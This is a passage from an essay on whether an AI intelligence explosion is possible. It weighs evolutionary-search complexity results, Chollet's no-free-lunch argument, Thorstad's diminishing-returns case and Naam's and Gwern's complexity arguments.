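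Evolution may also be slow even when an improvement is available at every step. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studies the NK model, in which a genome has N sites and the effect of each site depends on K others. When K is at least 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every path of improving steps to a peak is exponentially long. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in polynomial time on every NK landscape with K of at least 2.

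This is a worst-case result. One family of hard landscapes is enough to refute the assumption that evolution can always reach a peak quickly, but it does not show that typical landscapes are hard. Nor does the result imply that progress stops. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Strimbu, 2019) describes the proposal that this kind of hardness allows open-ended evolution, because a population that cannot reach a peak can keep adapting. If AI research had such a landscape, developers could keep finding improvements for a very long time, but the theorem does not determine how large those improvements would be.

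Evolution's method of search may also have changed. Some algorithms take longer as a problem grows, until they shift to another type of solution and become faster. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* compares the origin of complex cells to such a shift. A bound proved for the old method need not apply to the new one, and the same would be true if an AI system replaced its own search method.

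### Chollet and the no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence does not exist. The theorem is correct, but it averages over all possible problems, almost all of which have no pattern. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed the theorem as trivial and no help in understanding the limits of AI.

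The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had also published Yudkowsky's paper, answered with a coin-toss example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Someone who considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely will still expect even odds after 1,000 heads in a row. Laplace's rule, a simple formula for learning from past frequencies, gives a chance of 1,001 in 1,002 that the next toss is heads. The reply explains that such a rule has no advantage averaged over all sequences, but does well in a world with regularities.

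Chollet's premise also conflicts with what human researchers have already achieved. If AI research resembled a uniform random draw from all possible problems, they could have done no better than testing programs at random.

A weaker form of the argument still holds. A method that suits one kind of problem can fail on another. Heavy-tailed mutation, for example, works well on problems with gaps but fails on HotTopic functions. An AI system could therefore become extremely good at AI research without improving as much at, say, diplomacy. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. It would limit what an intelligence explosion could change, but the explosion could still happen.

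### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion relies partly on evidence that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that this "fishing-out" comes from the problems rather than the agents working on them, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

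On OneMax, fishing-out, where improvements get harder to find, depends on both the problem and the searcher. With 100 bits, the (1+1) EA's average wait for an improvement rises from about 4 evaluations at 50 ones to about 270 at 99. The algorithm that compares two strings succeeds half the time at every step, so its average wait stays at two evaluations until it finishes. On a needle function, by contrast, changing the searcher does not help.

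Thorstad can reply that human researchers' productivity has fallen even though they have changed their methods many times. This is good evidence that better methods do not automatically prevent fishing-out, but it does not show how quickly ideas would run out for AI systems that can remember every experiment or search in ways people cannot.

Thorstad also argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but gains in speed compound too. In an earlier example, each improvement made the next one 10% less likely per test but cut the time per test by 20%. After 100 such improvements, the wait for the next one is about 1/130,000 as long as the first wait. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out an explosion. Thorstad partly acknowledges this when he notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already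 include them.

His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If part of the process cannot speed up, each test takes some minimum time. This rules out singular growth, but not a large one-time acceleration or larger gains from each test.

Thorstad argues against Chalmers that a local observation cannot establish a lasting trend, but the same criticism applies to his own evidence. Falling productivity in drug research does not prove that returns to AI research will keep falling. He places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, because their prediction requires rapid growth to continue over many orders of magnitude. But slower growth could transform society too. Thorstad notes that intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in 20 years, though he thinks exponential growth is often too slow to count as an intelligence explosion.

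### Do hard problems prevent a decisive advantage?

Other skeptics appeal to computational complexity, the study of how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, recommends it as a firmer basis than intuitions about intelligence for judging what AI can do. The writer Ramez Naam used it to argue against a sudden takeoff. He reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Twice the ability can handle twice the difficulty, which corresponds to an intelligence of √2, or 1.41, about 70% of the AI's own level of 2.

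In this calculation, each designer starts from nothing. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor. In runtime theory terms, an elitist search would reject a worse design and continue from the current one.

If work accumulates in this way, Naam's assumption of squared difficulty leads to steady progress. Building a mind of level x takes x² units of work in total, and an AI at level x does x units per year, so its level rises by half a unit every year. Going from level 1 to 2 takes two years, and from 2 to 4 takes four. In the growth model, this is r = 0.5. Naam is right that there is no explosion, but the AI's successors do not get worse.

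Gwern argues more broadly against the claim that AI will have little effect because most important tasks are computationally hard. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but real tasks often don't require exact answers or involve the worst case. The traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Programs have nevertheless found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

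A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Complexity No Bar to AI* argues that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures the average difficulty of finding approximate answers. The runtime results for random mutation support both the essay and the commenter. The (1+1) EA's worst case of about nⁿ evaluations doesn't indicate how it performs on OneMax, but its n log n bound there is informative because it describes a particular kind of problem.

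Gwern also stresses that asymptotic results leave out constant factors. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, a million times as much computing power adds only 20 to the largest n a searcher can handle. If it takes n³ steps, the same increase multiplies the largest n by 100. Runtime theorems don't establish what a searcher could do with the extra 20 units in the first case, so even that gain could still be valuable.

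Small advantages can matter a lot in competition. Gwern calculates that a chess program rated 3,358 would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882, and 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and Gwern thinks each additional neuron brought diminishing returns, yet humans have remade much of the planet.

These examples show that AI could be dangerous even if the problems it works on are hard, but not that AI progress would accelerate. The chess program keeps its advantage over Carlsen even if it never improves again. Likewise, a company could gain a decisive lead with r below 1 if its AI systems started far enough ahead of their rivals.
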